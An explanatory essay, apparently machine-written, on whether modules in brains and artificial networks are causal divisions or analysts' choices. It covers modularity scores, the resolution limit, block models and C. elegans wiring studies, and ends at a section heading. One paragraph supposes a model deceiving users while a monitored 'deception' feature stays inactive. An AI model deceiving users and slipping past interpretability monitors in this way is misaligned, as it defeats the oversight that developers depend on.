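# Modules in biological and artificial neural networks: causal divisions or analysts' choices?

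## Modules, circuits and features, and what is in dispute

A module is a group of parts that people treat as one unit. Neuroscientists divide nervous systems into modules, usually by searching for groups of neurons with many connections among themselves and few to the rest. Other researchers divide artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models and image classifiers, into clusters of neurons, circuits, features, and parts of their parameters, the numbers set by training. The motive is much the same in both fields. A person can't follow billions of interacting parts one at a time but can reason about a few dozen pieces with known functions.

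Researchers disagree about whether a network has natural boundaries between its parts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how best to carve a trained network "at its joints". (Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by finding the mechanisms inside it.) Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object that this metaphor assumes, without examining the assumption, that a network has one natural decomposition regardless of what one wants to explain. If it does, a method that misses the joints is wrong even when its output looks tidy; otherwise, two good methods can divide the same network differently without either being mistaken.

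### Neurons, weights and graphs

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires, or sends out a pulse, when their combined effect is strong enough. The pulse reaches other neurons at synapses, the contact points between cells. Synapses vary in how strongly they affect the receiving cell, and some make it less likely to fire.

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation:

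activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) uses tanh for f, which maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. If the incoming numbers are 0.5 and 1.0, their weights are 2 and −1, and the bias is 0.2, the total is (2 × 0.5) + (−1 × 1.0) + 0.2 = 0.2, and tanh(0.2) is about 0.20.

Training sets a network's weights, which then usually stay fixed while the activations change with every input. A language model, for example, has the same weights whether the prompt is about cooking or chemistry. In a brain, the strength of a synapse roughly corresponds to a weight, and a neuron's firing rate to an activation. But synapses keep changing throughout life, and nobody can measure the strength of every synapse in an animal, whereas anyone who has a trained network's files can read and change every number in it.

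Researchers in both fields represent these systems as graphs, which are nodes joined by edges. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) gives the usual scheme, in which neurons are nodes and the connections between them are directed edges. Edges can also be weighted, or merely present or absent. Researchers can't map the human brain this way cell by cell, because it has roughly 100 billion neurons with at least 10,000 synapses each (*Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling*), so they use coarser nodes. In *The impact of graph construction scheme and community detection algorithm*, the nodes are small volumes of tissue and the edges are the tracts of nerve fibre between them. *Rich-club in the brain’s macrostructure* describes another kind of graph, in which an edge records a statistical dependence between the measured activity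 of two regions. One brain therefore yields several graphs, and the analyst decides what counts as a node or an edge before searching for modules.

### Circuits, features and interventions

A car's cooling system is an everyday example of a module. The radiator, pump, hoses and thermostat are separate parts, but a mechanic treats them as one unit with a single function.

In research on trained networks, a circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers credit with producing one behaviour. A car's brake lights have a circuit in much the same sense, made up of the pedal switch, wires, battery and bulbs. The battery is also part of the horn's circuit. Circuits can overlap in this way, whereas many methods for finding modules put each part in exactly one group.

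A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of many neurons' activations. With a pair of stereo speakers, for example, how far to the left a voice seems to be depends on the difference between the speakers' volumes, and how loud it is depends on their sum, so neither property can be read from one speaker alone. Researchers turned to directions because the more obvious parts of a network had worked poorly as units of analysis. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons, in both artificial and biological networks, respond to several different kinds of thing, and that attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words) do too. Whole layers seem too coarse.

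Williams and colleagues point out that the same literature sometimes uses "feature" for the direction inside the network and sometimes for the property outside it, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Two researchers can agree on the direction and still disagree about what it stands for.

In an intervention, someone changes one part of a system from outside and records what else changes, for example by turning down one radiator valve and noting which rooms get colder. An ablation is an intervention that removes a part's contribution, as when an electrician pulls a fuse to see what stops working.

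Analysts can ablate, or "remove", a contribution in a network in several ways, and the choice affects the answer. The neuron in the example above had an intact activation of 0.20. Setting its first input to zero gives an activation of about −0.66. Setting that input to its average over many network inputs, say 0.4, gives 0. Replacing it with its value on some other network input, say 0.9, gives about 0.76. By the first two tests, the input had been raising the neuron's activation, and by the last, it had been lowering it.

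### Three meanings of "module"

The word "module" can mean a group of units in a network that are heavily connected to each other, a group that are active at the same times, or a group that can be switched off without impairing the rest of the network. These groups may coincide, but they don't have to.

In the wiring sense, a module is a group of nodes with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. A researcher needs only the graph to find one. Algorithms for detecting modules nearly always start from this definition. The modularity score of a division compares the number of edges inside its groups with the number expected by chance.

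In the activity sense, a module is a group of parts that are active together. In people, the evidence usually comes from fMRI, which measures blood flow as a proxy for neural activity. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeat a warning from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson that an image of a car's speedometer would show how fast the car is going but very little about what moves it. Similarly, shared activity doesn't show what causes it, since two regions may be active together because one drives the other or because a third region drives both.

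The causal meaning of "module" is the most demanding. *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) counts two processes as modules if and only if an experimenter can change each independently of the other. This requires one manipulation that changes only the first process and another that changes only the second. In one experiment the paper reviews, people pressed keys in response to digits. The quality of the digit changed the time before the motor cortex began preparing one hand by 34 milliseconds and the time after that by about 1. The complexity of the key-press changed the earlier period by 4 milliseconds and the later one by 21.

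People easily confuse the meanings of "module", both because "functional module" can refer to parts that are active together or to parts that do a distinct job, and because the groups tend to overlap. *Kuramoto model simulation of neural hubs and dynamic synchrony* placed 11 commonly reported functional modules on a wiring map of 219 brain regions, based on scans of 40 people, and found denser wiring inside the modules than across the map as a whole. But this overlap is only a tendency. In a small artificial network with two densely wired halves, Béna and Goodman found that the halves took on clearly separate jobs only when very few connections ran between them. A wiring diagram alone is weak evidence about what a researcher could alter separately.

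### Four questions for any method

The same four questions help to show how much of a method's result comes from the system, whether the result is groups of worm neurons or features of a language model.

1. Does the structure exceed chance? A determined search will find groups with extra connections inside them even in a random network. The remedy is a null model, a randomised network that serves as the comparison. The analyst has to decide what the randomising preserves (the number of connections each node has, for example), and structure that stands out against one null model may look ordinary against another.

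2. Do other reasonable settings or methods give the same boundaries? Many methods have a dial. A resolution parameter, for instance, makes an algorithm favour larger or smaller groups, and when researchers partition a neural network they do not know the right number and size of groups beforehand. Features have a similar problem, which Williams and colleagues discuss under the name "feature splitting": experimenters' choices determine whether the same network yields fewer, broader features or more numerous, finer ones, and researchers lack a principled basis for picking between them.

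3. Do interventions treat inside and outside differently? If a boundary means anything causally, changing a part should have one pattern of effects within its group and a different, usually weaker, one beyond it. "No effect outside" is the hard half to establish. Sternberg stresses that a failure to detect an effect may only reflect noisy data, so a claim that something stayed the same needs a measurement precise enough to have caught a change that mattered. Removing one part at a time can also mislead. Béna and Goodman cite work showing that single lesions may be insufficient for inferring what causes what in a brain, and may even give biased results.

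4. Does the result hold on new data or a retrained network? New data might be another recording from the same animal, or text that the analyst did not use when drawing the boundary. If the boundary shifts, it belonged at least partly to the sample. Retraining tests something else. Two networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights could end up with different internal divisions, each of them real, so a boundary that fails to reappear may still be a fact about the network in which the analyst found it. It just does not license a general claim about networks of that type.

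A division can do well on some of these and badly on others. Two groups of neurons that respond to different halves of the visual field might beat any null model, show up under every algorithm and reappear in every recording. We still wouldn't know whether one group would function normally if the other were silenced.

### How much depends on the analyst

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses the example of heat flowing through an insulated building divided into rooms, which are divided into cubicles. The outer wall lets no heat through, the room walls let through a little, and the cubicle partitions let through a lot.

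The outer wall is a boundary for any question about heat, and the system alone determines where it lies. The equivalent in a network would be two groups of neurons with no path from either to the other. Changing one group could not affect the other, so the boundary would hold for every behaviour and every standard of evidence. Such boundaries are probably rare in brains and trained networks, where almost everything connects to almost everything else by some route.

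The walls between rooms are different because they affect how heat spreads. A minute after someone switches on a heater, the places that share a temperature might be single cubicles. After an hour, they might be whole rooms. The analyst has to choose the behaviour (warming over an hour, say) and a standard (within half a degree, say). The walls then determine where the lines go, and two people with thermometers will draw them in the same places.

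If we remove the walls and partitions and put the heater at one end of a long hall, the temperature falls smoothly from that end to the other. Specifying the hour and the half degree as before does not settle where the zone boundaries go, because grouping outwards from the heater usually puts them in different places than grouping from the far wall. These boundaries are analyst-chosen because they move when the analyst changes a setting that nothing in the system determines. A causally principled boundary is one that interventions support and that other acceptable methods recover. The walls between rooms can qualify just as well as the outer wall.

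A boundary can depend on a question without being arbitrary. As Kaiser explains in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, a realist about biological mechanisms can accept that scientists choose which phenomenon to study for their own reasons, and still hold that fully specifying the phenomenon fixes the boundary of the mechanism responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) likewise ties what is in a mechanism to relevance to the phenomenon. Kaiser also reports the philosopher William Bechtel's opposing view that scientists impose the boundaries and that mechanisms do not exist as bounded things. She adds that drawing a boundary by the strength of interactions seems to require a threshold, which will depend on researchers' practical concerns.

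Relying on a threshold does not by itself defeat the claim that a module is a causal division, just as the half degree did not. A surgeon or a safety engineer may have good grounds for tolerating side effects up to a certain size. The claim is weaker when the threshold has no such grounds and changing it moves the boundary. Neither philosophical position settles in advance which situation a given brain or network is in. To find out, researchers have to hold the behaviour and the standard fixed, vary everything else, and check whether the boundary moves.

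### What rides on the answer

According to Sharkey and colleagues, the field's goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in unseen situations. Each goal depends on the analyst having correctly located the systems' parts.

An analyst may find a circuit for some behaviour using one set of prompts, then use it to predict what the model will do on others. That prediction has no basis if different parts of the network produce the behaviour on the other prompts. Similarly, deleting a module that supposedly holds dangerous knowledge will fail to remove the knowledge if some of it lies outside the module, and will damage unrelated abilities if they lie partly inside it.

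Claims about safety are the most vulnerable to disagreement over how to divide a network. Suppose a developer reports that a model was not deceiving its users because the feature for deception stayed inactive. A different setting of the same method might have split that feature into several, only one of which the developer was watching. The report would then be wrong about the model, even though the watched feature did stay inactive. Testing helps only partly. Sharkey and colleagues describe a process in which researchers first decompose the network, then form hypotheses about what each component does, and then check them. When a check fails, the fault may lie in the description of a component or in the decision to treat it as a component at all, and researchers cannot tell which from the failure alone.

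## How dense interconnection is scored, and what the score leaves open

According to Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, the most popular way to find modules in a wiring diagram is to search for the division with the highest modularity score. The physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced this score:

Q = sum over groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

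Here m is the number of edges in the whole network, and L is the number with both ends inside the group. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, and d is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the group.

The second term is the share we would expect by chance. Suppose someone cut every edge in half and rejoined the loose ends at random. If a group has d of the 2m ends, the probability that both ends of a given edge fall in that group is about (d/2m)². Each node keeps its degree in this null model.

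Two triangles joined by one edge have six nodes and seven edges. Each triangle contains three edges, and its nodes have degrees of 2, 2 and 3, which sum to d = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.179, so Q is 0.357. If we move the node at one end of the bridging edge into the other triangle's group, Q falls to 0.122. Putting all six nodes in one group gives exactly 0, because every edge is then inside the group, which is also what we would expect by chance.

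### How algorithms search for a high score

Six nodes can be divided into groups in 203 ways, few enough to check them all, but 30 nodes can be divided in more than 10²³ ways. Maximising Q is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best division of a large network, so researchers use approximate methods that usually find a good one.

The Louvain algorithm raises Q greedily. It starts with every node in its own group, then visits the nodes one by one and moves each into the neighbouring group that raises Q the most. In our example, pairing a node at one end of the bridge with another node in its triangle raises Q by 0.082. Pairing it with the node across the bridge raises Q by 0.051, so the algorithm chooses the pairing within the triangle. When no single move raises Q, it shrinks each group to a single node, adds up the edges between groups,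 and starts again on the smaller network. The order in which it visits the nodes can change the result.

Louvain sometimes produces a group in which some members have no path to each other inside the group. The Leiden algorithm, a later revision, prevents this by checking each group and splitting it if necessary before shrinking it.

Spectral algorithms build a table with a row and a column for each node. Each entry is the number of edges between two nodes minus the number expected by chance. The algorithms then compute the table's leading eigenvector, which gives each node a number and captures the strongest overall pattern in the table. Nodes with positive numbers go into one group and nodes with negative numbers into the other. For our six nodes, this separates the two triangles. The algorithms keep splitting each group until another split would not raise Q.

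Some disagreements between these algorithms only mean that one of them searched better. A better search can't fix a flaw in Q itself, though.

### The resolution limit

One example network has 30 groups of five nodes arranged in a ring. Within each group, every node has an edge to every other, making the group a clique, and a single edge runs from each clique to the next. Almost anyone would say that the modules are the 30 cliques. Each clique has 10 internal edges and a d of 22, and with the 30 edges between cliques, m is 330. Treating the cliques as separate groups gives Q = 30 × [10/330 − (22/660)²] = 0.876. If we merge neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs, each pair has 21 internal edges and a d of 44, and Q rises to 15 × [21/330 − (44/660)²] = 0.888, even though this division is the wrong one.

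This happens because the null model spreads each clique's 22 edge ends over the whole network. The expected number of edges between any two cliques is then 22 × 22/660 ≈ 0.73. Neighbouring cliques have one edge between them, which is more than expected, so merging them raises Q. Good and colleagues derive the ring size at which this begins. For five-node cliques, pairs score higher than separate cliques once the ring has more than 22 cliques, and trios score higher than pairs above 66. Whether the best-scoring division separates two neighbouring cliques therefore depends on how many cliques are elsewhere in the ring, even if the two cliques and the edge between them stay the same.

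Peixoto (2021) explains in *Modularity maximization considered harmful* that, in a connected network, the division with the highest Q never has more than √(2m) groups. For the ring, that limit is 25 groups, fewer than its 30 cliques. Peixoto also generated a network with 30 built-in communities (another word for modules), but maximising Q recovered only 18 groups, several of which combined two real communities.

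Small modules don't always disappear in this way. Good and colleagues describe a second network with the same cliques, in which each clique has weak connections to all the others instead of one full edge to each neighbour. The total weight leaving each clique is the same as before, yet merging two cliques now lowers Q however many cliques there are. Unlike those in the ring, the connections between cliques in this network resemble the random pattern that the null model assumes.

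### Why tuning the resolution does not solve the problem

The usual remedy is to multiply the second term by a resolution parameter, γ:

Q = sum over groups of [L/m − γ(d/2m)²]

Raising γ increases the penalty for large groups. At γ = 2, the separate cliques score higher than the pairs:

| Division of the ring | Q at γ = 1 | Q at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 separate cliques | 0.876 | 0.842 |
| 15 merged pairs | 0.888 | 0.821 |

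The order reverses at a γ of about 1.36, according to a formula in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011). But the ring is an easy case because its modules are all the same size. Lancichinetti and Fortunato point out that modules in real networks tend to vary greatly in size.

They consider a network of two small cliques and one large patch of random wiring, with a single edge joining each pair of these parts. They assume, as they say most scholars do, that a clique is a perfect module and that a random patch has no modules inside it, so the right answer is three groups. If γ is too low, merging the two cliques raises Q. If γ is too high, splitting the patch raises Q, because even random wiring can be cut into halves with fewer edges between them than expected.

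No value of γ avoids both errors if

(total degree of one clique)² < (edges inside the patch) / α

where α is the fraction of the patch's edges that its best halving cuts. For cliques of 13 nodes and a patch whose nodes average 100 edges each, this happens once the patch has more than about 230 nodes. At 300 nodes, their formulas require a γ above about 1.2 to keep the cliques apart and below about 0.9 to keep the patch whole. The size of the whole network doesn't appear in the condition, so embedding these three parts in a larger network would not help.

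Lancichinetti and Fortunato report the same problem in benchmark networks whose built-in modules vary widely in size. No value of γ recovered these modules, even when other methods found them easily. When Peixoto added a larger community to his generated network, maximising Q both merged small communities and split the large one.

Good and colleagues add that it is unclear how to identify the correct γ without first defining a true module. A researcher who tries several values and keeps the division that looks right is relying on knowledge from outside the wiring diagram. That knowledge may be good, but it means the wiring alone didn't determine the boundaries.

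### Many divisions with nearly the same score

There are two ways to merge the ring's cliques into 15 neighbouring pairs, depending on whether the first clique joins the second or the thirtieth. Both score 0.888, the highest value possible at γ = 1, yet they have no group in common. The about 1.9 million possible mixtures of single cliques and neighbouring pairs all score between 0.876 and 0.888.

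Good and colleagues show that this problem is general. In a network of k similar groups with few edges between them, merging two groups lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. Even if the groups form a chain, there are 2^(k−1) ways to combine neighbours, because each of the k − 1 links can be kept or cut. For 20 groups that is 524,288. If every group connects to every other, there are more than 50 trillion ways. Merging many groups lowers Q more than merging two, so not all of these divisions score close to the best one. But the number that do grows exponentially with the number of groups, so the most modular networks also have the most divisions that score nearly as well as the best.

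This matters because rival divisions can disagree about the large modules as well as the small ones. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring divisions of a metabolic network with 482 nodes and 1,223 edges, that of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. They kept the nine largest groups in each division and merged all the others into one. This should have made the divisions much more alike if they had differed mostly in their small groups, but the average distance between them fell by only 0.05%. Almost half of the disagreement came from the composition of the two largest groups.

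A published partition is usually one of many high-scoring divisions of a network. To claim that two nodes belong to the same module, an analyst needs support from many of these divisions, and running one algorithm repeatedly may not provide it. Some algorithms return the same division every time and so reveal no alternatives. Others return different divisions but cover only part of the range. On the bacterium's network, the average density of modules varied only about half as much across Louvain's divisions as across those from a slower and more random search. Louvain runs can therefore agree because the algorithm's search favors certain divisions.

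Conclusions about the average density of modules are safer than conclusions about their membership. The two searches gave similar average densities, 1.52 for Louvain and 1.42 for the slower search, even though the memberships differed. Good and colleagues expect the method to work well on small networks with only a few modules that don't overlap or nest inside one another. For larger networks, they suggest combining many high-scoring divisions to find the groupings those divisions share, though it is difficult to collect an unbiased sample of them.

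### Why random networks also score well

The second term of Q is the number of internal edges expected in a group chosen without looking at the edges. Algorithms use the edges to choose groups, so in a random network they select groups that have extra internal edges by chance.

Peixoto demonstrated this with random networks of 1,000 nodes, each with five edges. Dividing the nodes into 15 groups at random gave a Q near 0, as the formula predicts. Maximising Q gave a much higher score and 15 apparently clear communities, although the network had been generated without them. He compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses of the same data and reports only the ones that look significant.

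No fixed value of Q separates real structure from chance, because random networks can also have substantial scores. The formula that Lancichinetti and Fortunato use gives the best division of a random network into two halves a Q of about 0.17 when every node has 20 edges, and about 0.24 when every node has 10. The maximum Q also tends to rise with the size of the network. Good and colleagues mention a map of 118 million web pages with a Q of at least 0.984, and caution that such a value may not mean the network is especially modular.

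A fairer test is to randomise the network, run the same search on the randomised copies, and compare the highest scores. This test addresses the first of the four questions, whether the structure exceeds chance, but only for the network as a whole. A network with one real module and random wiring elsewhere could pass, and the algorithm would still divide up the random part. Peixoto's results suggest this is a serious concern. He maximised Q on 263 real networks and on randomised versions that preserved every node's degree. The number of groups found in a randomised version correlated strongly with the number found in the original.

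The standard null model also assumes that any node can connect to any other, which Good and colleagues say is rarely accurate for real systems. In a network laid out in space, for instance, nearby nodes may connect more often because they are close. A null model that accounted for distance would predict more edges inside a compact group, so the group might no longer seem unusually dense.

### Describing a network or explaining it

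Peixoto (2021), in *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection*, attributes these failures to confusing two aims. A descriptive method finds groups that meet some criterion, such as a high Q. An analyst uses an inferential method to work out what process could have produced the arrangement of edges, and whether groups played any part in it.

He compares the difference to the famous "face" in photographs of Mars. The picture does look like a face, but the explanation is a mountain. Similarly, most descriptive methods would divide his example of a random network into 13 communities. These groups do have many more edges within them than between them. But if the same random process generates a second network with the same nodes, its dense groups will be unrelated to the first 13. Nodes in the same group were no more likely to connect than nodes in different groups.

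Peixoto proposes choosing between descriptive and inferential methods by asking whether the conclusions would become less useful if the network turned out to be completely random. Chip designers divide a circuit into blocks with few connections between them so that they can place connected transistors close together. The chip works equally well however the wiring pattern arose, so a descriptive method is enough. The same is true of dividing computing tasks between processors. Explaining why a network has the structure it has requires an inferential method, and Peixoto thinks most scientific uses of community detection are of this kind. He calls the use of modularity maximisation in recent network research a "red flag" for careless methods.

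Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017), in *Different approaches to community detection*, argue that people divide networks for different reasons, that these differences can be hard to see when the mathematics is similar, and that the purpose should guide the choice of algorithm. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) treats having several definitions of a community as a strength, since different processes generate different networks. However, Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call the task "an ill-defined problem", with no agreed definition of a community and no agreed way to validate an algorithm.

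Peixoto's own example gives defenders of descriptive methods a good argument. Only 13 edges run between the 13 groups in his random network, and removing them would break it into 13 pieces. He acknowledges that this could help contain an epidemic. A disease has few routes out of such a group, whether the edges were placed by design or by chance. So a division that doesn't exceed chance may still be informative about what can spread through the network, while one that clearly exceeds chance is mainly evidence about how the network formed. People who study brains or trained networks often want to know both, and they can't infer one from the other.

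### Stochastic block models and the choices they leave

The main inferential alternative is the stochastic block model, which generates networks by assigning each node to a group and giving each pair of groups a probability that their nodes connect. Nodes in the same group might connect with a probability of 0.5, for example, and nodes in different groups with a probability of 0.02. Given a network's actual edges, the method calculates which group assignments would most probably have produced them. A common version also accounts for each node's degree, so that a few very well-connected nodes aren't grouped together merely because they have many edges.

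Adding groups never worsens the fit to the edges, so the method limits their number by also counting the bits needed to describe them. The most probable division is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the network, in bits, where the description first states the groups and then lists the edges. An additional group is justified only if it shortens the list of edges by more bits than it takes to state the group. In a random network no additional group does this reliably, so the method returns a single group containing every node.

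Peixoto reports that a block model recovered all 30 communities without error on the generated network where maximising Q had found 18 groups. It also gave the right answer after he added the larger community. Both tests favour the block model, because a block model generated the networks, but there is also evidence from real networks. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) compares 16 methods and tests how well they predict edges on 572 real networks. Peixoto cites these tests as evidence that modularity maximisation and other descriptive methods systematically mistake noise for structure. The paper also discusses a theorem that no method can be best on every network.

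Block models also require the analyst to make decisions, starting with what kind of group to look for. A general block model groups nodes that connect to the rest of the network in similar ways, even if they have no edges to each other. It might find a core and a periphery, or two groups whose edges all run from one to the other. Such groups need not be densely interconnected. An analyst who wants only dense groups can use a restricted version, which may divide the same network differently.

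The analyst also decides which other processes the model includes. The long version of *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection* (2021) compares several models of the interactions between proteins in the wild turkey. Adding a rule that tends to connect nodes with a shared neighbour gave a far shorter description than a model with dense groups alone could. The rule itself creates dense clumps, which a researcher who left it out might have mistaken for groups. Comparing description lengths can show which of the proposed models is best, but a researcher has to think of the right model before it can be compared.

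The result also depends on the prior, which is the probability assigned to each division before anyone looks at the edges. Our two triangles are small enough for the prior to decide the result. There are 6,435 ways to place seven edges among six nodes, so describing the network without groups takes log₂ 6,435 ≈ 12.7 bits. With the triangles as groups, it takes 5.2 bits to state how many edges fall inside and between them, and 3.2 bits to state which of nine possible bridges is the real one. That is 4.3 bits fewer, before adding any extra bits needed to state the groups, which the prior determines.

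If the analyst treats all 203 divisions as equally probable beforehand, stating two groups takes no more bits than stating one, and the two triangles give the shorter description. Another common prior assigns equal probability to every number of groups, then to every combination of group sizes, then to every assignment of nodes to groups of those sizes. Under this prior, stating the two groups takes 6.6 more bits than stating one, and a single group of six gives the shorter description. In a large network with strong groups, the evidence usually outweighs such differences.

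Even after the analyst has chosen a model and a prior, several divisions may be almost equally probable. Good and colleagues warn that the likelihood functions behind block models can have as many near-equal solutions as Q does. Peixoto proposes reporting the whole range of probable divisions. If they agree, the network supports one account of its groups, and if they fall into several clusters, it supports several. Widespread disagreement can also indicate that the model fits the network poorly.

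## The nervous systems of a worm and a fly

The adult hermaphrodite of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped almost all of its synapses and measured how the other neurons in its head respond when they activate a single one. They can look for modules in both sets of data and compare them, which makes the worm unusually good for testing whether modules in the wiring are also causal units.

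John White and colleagues published the first full wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system in 1986. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices under an electron microscope, and traced each neuron from one photograph to the next. Later teams corrected and extended the diagram. Every neuron has a name, and most come in left and right pairs, such as AVAL and AVAR. Biologists long thought the wiring was nearly identical in every worm, although Onuchin, Chernizova and colleagues mention growing doubts about this in *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks* (2023).

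### Turning the wiring diagram into a graph

*Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) uses a graph with 473 nodes and 6,951 edges. The graph has more nodes than the worm has neurons because it also includes muscle cells. Each edge has a weight that estimates the strength of the connection from the total size of its synapses. The size of a synapse is the number of consecutive slices it appears in. If a neuron makes two synapses onto the same target, one of size 5 and one of size 3, the edge has a weight of 8.

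These are chemical synapses, in which one cell releases a substance that acts on another, so the edge has a direction. Neurons also have electrical synapses, or gap junctions, channels that join two cells directly and may carry current either way. Emmons turns each gap junction into two opposite edges, each with half the weight. A gap junction that spans ten slices adds 5 to the edge from the first neuron to the second and 5 to the edge back. He then adds the chemical and electrical weights together.

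Halving the weight stops a gap junction from counting twice, but a slice of gap junction still adds as much to the sum as a slice of chemical synapse, and the photographs can't show whether it should. In *Topological Cluster Analysis Reveals the Systemic Organization of the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome* (2011), Sohn, Choi and colleagues instead count synapses without measuring them, and give each gap junction its full weight in both directions. Onuchin and colleagues leave out gap junctions because they work differently from chemical synapses, and ignore the size and direction of the chemical ones.

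| | Emmons | Sohn and colleagues | Onuchin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 473 neurons and muscles | 279 neurons | 280 neurons |
| Pharynx | included | left out | left out |
| Edge weight | total size of synapses | number of synapses | none |
| Gap junctions | half weight each way | full weight each way | left out |
| Groups found | 10 | 5 | 10 |

How gap junctions are treated could matter a good deal. They make up about a fifth of the connections in Emmons's data outside the pharynx, the muscular tube through which the worm feeds, and they are hard to recognise in the photographs. Emmons found disproportionately many in the tail, which might be a real feature of the worm or an error in preparing or reading the images. He thinks the recorded junctions are mostly reliable, partly because the same ones tend to appear on the left and the right. He thinks any error is probably that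 junctions in the head were missed.

### Three divisions of the wiring

Emmons used a spectral algorithm and got ten communities with a Q of 0.517. One contains the neurons and muscles of the pharynx. Three contain small groups of muscles involved in egg-laying and defecation, and another contains most of the body-wall muscles and the motor neurons that drive them. The others mostly group related kinds of sensory neurons with the neurons they signal to. Emmons suggests that three of these control searches right at the worm's nose, nearby, and farther away, respectively.

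Emmons offers the division only as a starting point. He writes that the boundaries vary with the algorithm and with "an unavoidable arbitrary threshold parameter", and that their exact location may depend heavily on particular connections. For example, the algorithm separated the neurons SIADL and SIADR from their close relatives SIAVL and SIAVR, which he thinks probably doesn't reflect any difference in function. It also put the left and right members of the pair AIM in different communities. When he drew the network so that strongly connected cells lay close together, many of the communities had no visible gap between them.

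Standard algorithms also split pairs in Sohn and colleagues' data, where one separated eight of the 93 left-right pairs and another separated nine. The two members of a pair usually do similar jobs, so the researchers considered these divisions biologically implausible and required every pair to stay together. The best division from more than 10,000 randomised searches under this rule had five clusters and a Q of 0.490. Randomised versions of the network averaged 0.283, so the structure clearly exceeds chance by that standard.

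The symmetry rule also made the results more stable. The divisions with a Q above 0.480 differed from each other by about 0.12, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the largest possible difference). But the rule came from what biologists already knew about the neurons, and the wiring alone had favoured splitting some pairs.

Onuchin and colleagues were more concerned about the small number of connections. Many spectral methods are related to an imaginary walker that moves along edges at random. In a sparse network, the walker keeps stepping back and forth between a highly connected neuron and its partners, so the leading eigenvectors reflect these hubs rather than groups. Onuchin and colleagues did not let the walker return to the neuron it had just left. They made a table of the remaining moves and counted the eigenvalues (numbers that measure the strength of each pattern in the table) that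 fell outside the range expected by chance. There were ten, which suggests ten groups.

A sparse network may not contain enough edges to tell all its groups apart, however. The condition for doing so is

c_in − c_out > k√c

where k is the number of groups. To get c_in and c_out, we multiply the number of neurons by the probability of a connection within a group and between groups, respectively, and c is the average of the two. One of the researchers' test networks, modelled on the worm, has 279 neurons and probabilities of 0.22 and 0.05. This makes c_in 61.4, c_out 14.0 and c 37.7, so the condition holds for seven groups but not for eight. In the real data, an older map with about half as many connections supported seven groups, and the newer map supported all ten. Some of the disagreement about the number of groups may therefore come from incomplete maps.

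With better data, the number of groups still depends on the method. Infomap, an algorithm that looks for groups in which a random walker tends to stay, found only three groups in the newer map, with about the same Q as the ten groups (roughly 0.38). Other researchers had applied two methods to the older map and found six groups with one and nine with the other.

### Where the divisions agree

The two sets of ten groups differ. Four of Emmons's communities consist of the pharynx and the small muscle groups, which have no counterpart in the graph that Onuchin and colleagues divided. We can learn more by following particular neurons.

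All three studies group many of the sensory neurons that detect chemicals with interneurons that receive their signals, such as AIZ. (An interneuron passes signals between other neurons.) All three also keep AVA, AVD and PVC together. These command interneurons drive the motor neurons for crawling forwards and backwards. Emmons, like Sohn and colleagues, groups them with the neurons that sense touch on the body, which matches a circuit that biologists had already worked out by experiment. Sohn and colleagues recount that destroying AVD stops worms from responding to a touch at the front, and destroying PVC stops them from responding to a touch at the back.

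The same two studies separate another command interneuron, AVE, from the rest. Sohn and colleagues point out that destroying the AVE pair alone causes no defect in crawling. This is consistent with AVE's separate position, but also with other neurons making up for the loss.

To test the match with known circuits more formally, they compared their clusters with the functional roles of 84 neurons. The difference was 0.348 on the same scale from 0 to 1, against an average of 0.893 for random groupings. This is good evidence that the clusters are related to function, but the random groupings were matched to the clusters only in size. Since many of the 84 neurons come in pairs that share a role, a fairer comparison would also have kept those pairs together.

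The divisions differ more in how they group motor neurons and in whether they separate left from right. Most of the motor neurons that move the body lie in a nerve cord along the belly. Emmons and Sohn and colleagues spread them mainly over two groups, while Onuchin and colleagues spread them over four, two for the front half of the worm and two for the back. Onuchin and colleagues also found two head groups that divide largely by side, which the symmetry rule would have prevented. One has 28 neurons, 27 of them on the right, and the other has 29, 21 of them on the left.

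The maps used in these studies all come from White's original images. Agreement between the studies therefore shows that different methods can recover some of the same groups from nearly the same data, but not that the groups would reappear in maps of other worms.

### Activating one neuron at a time

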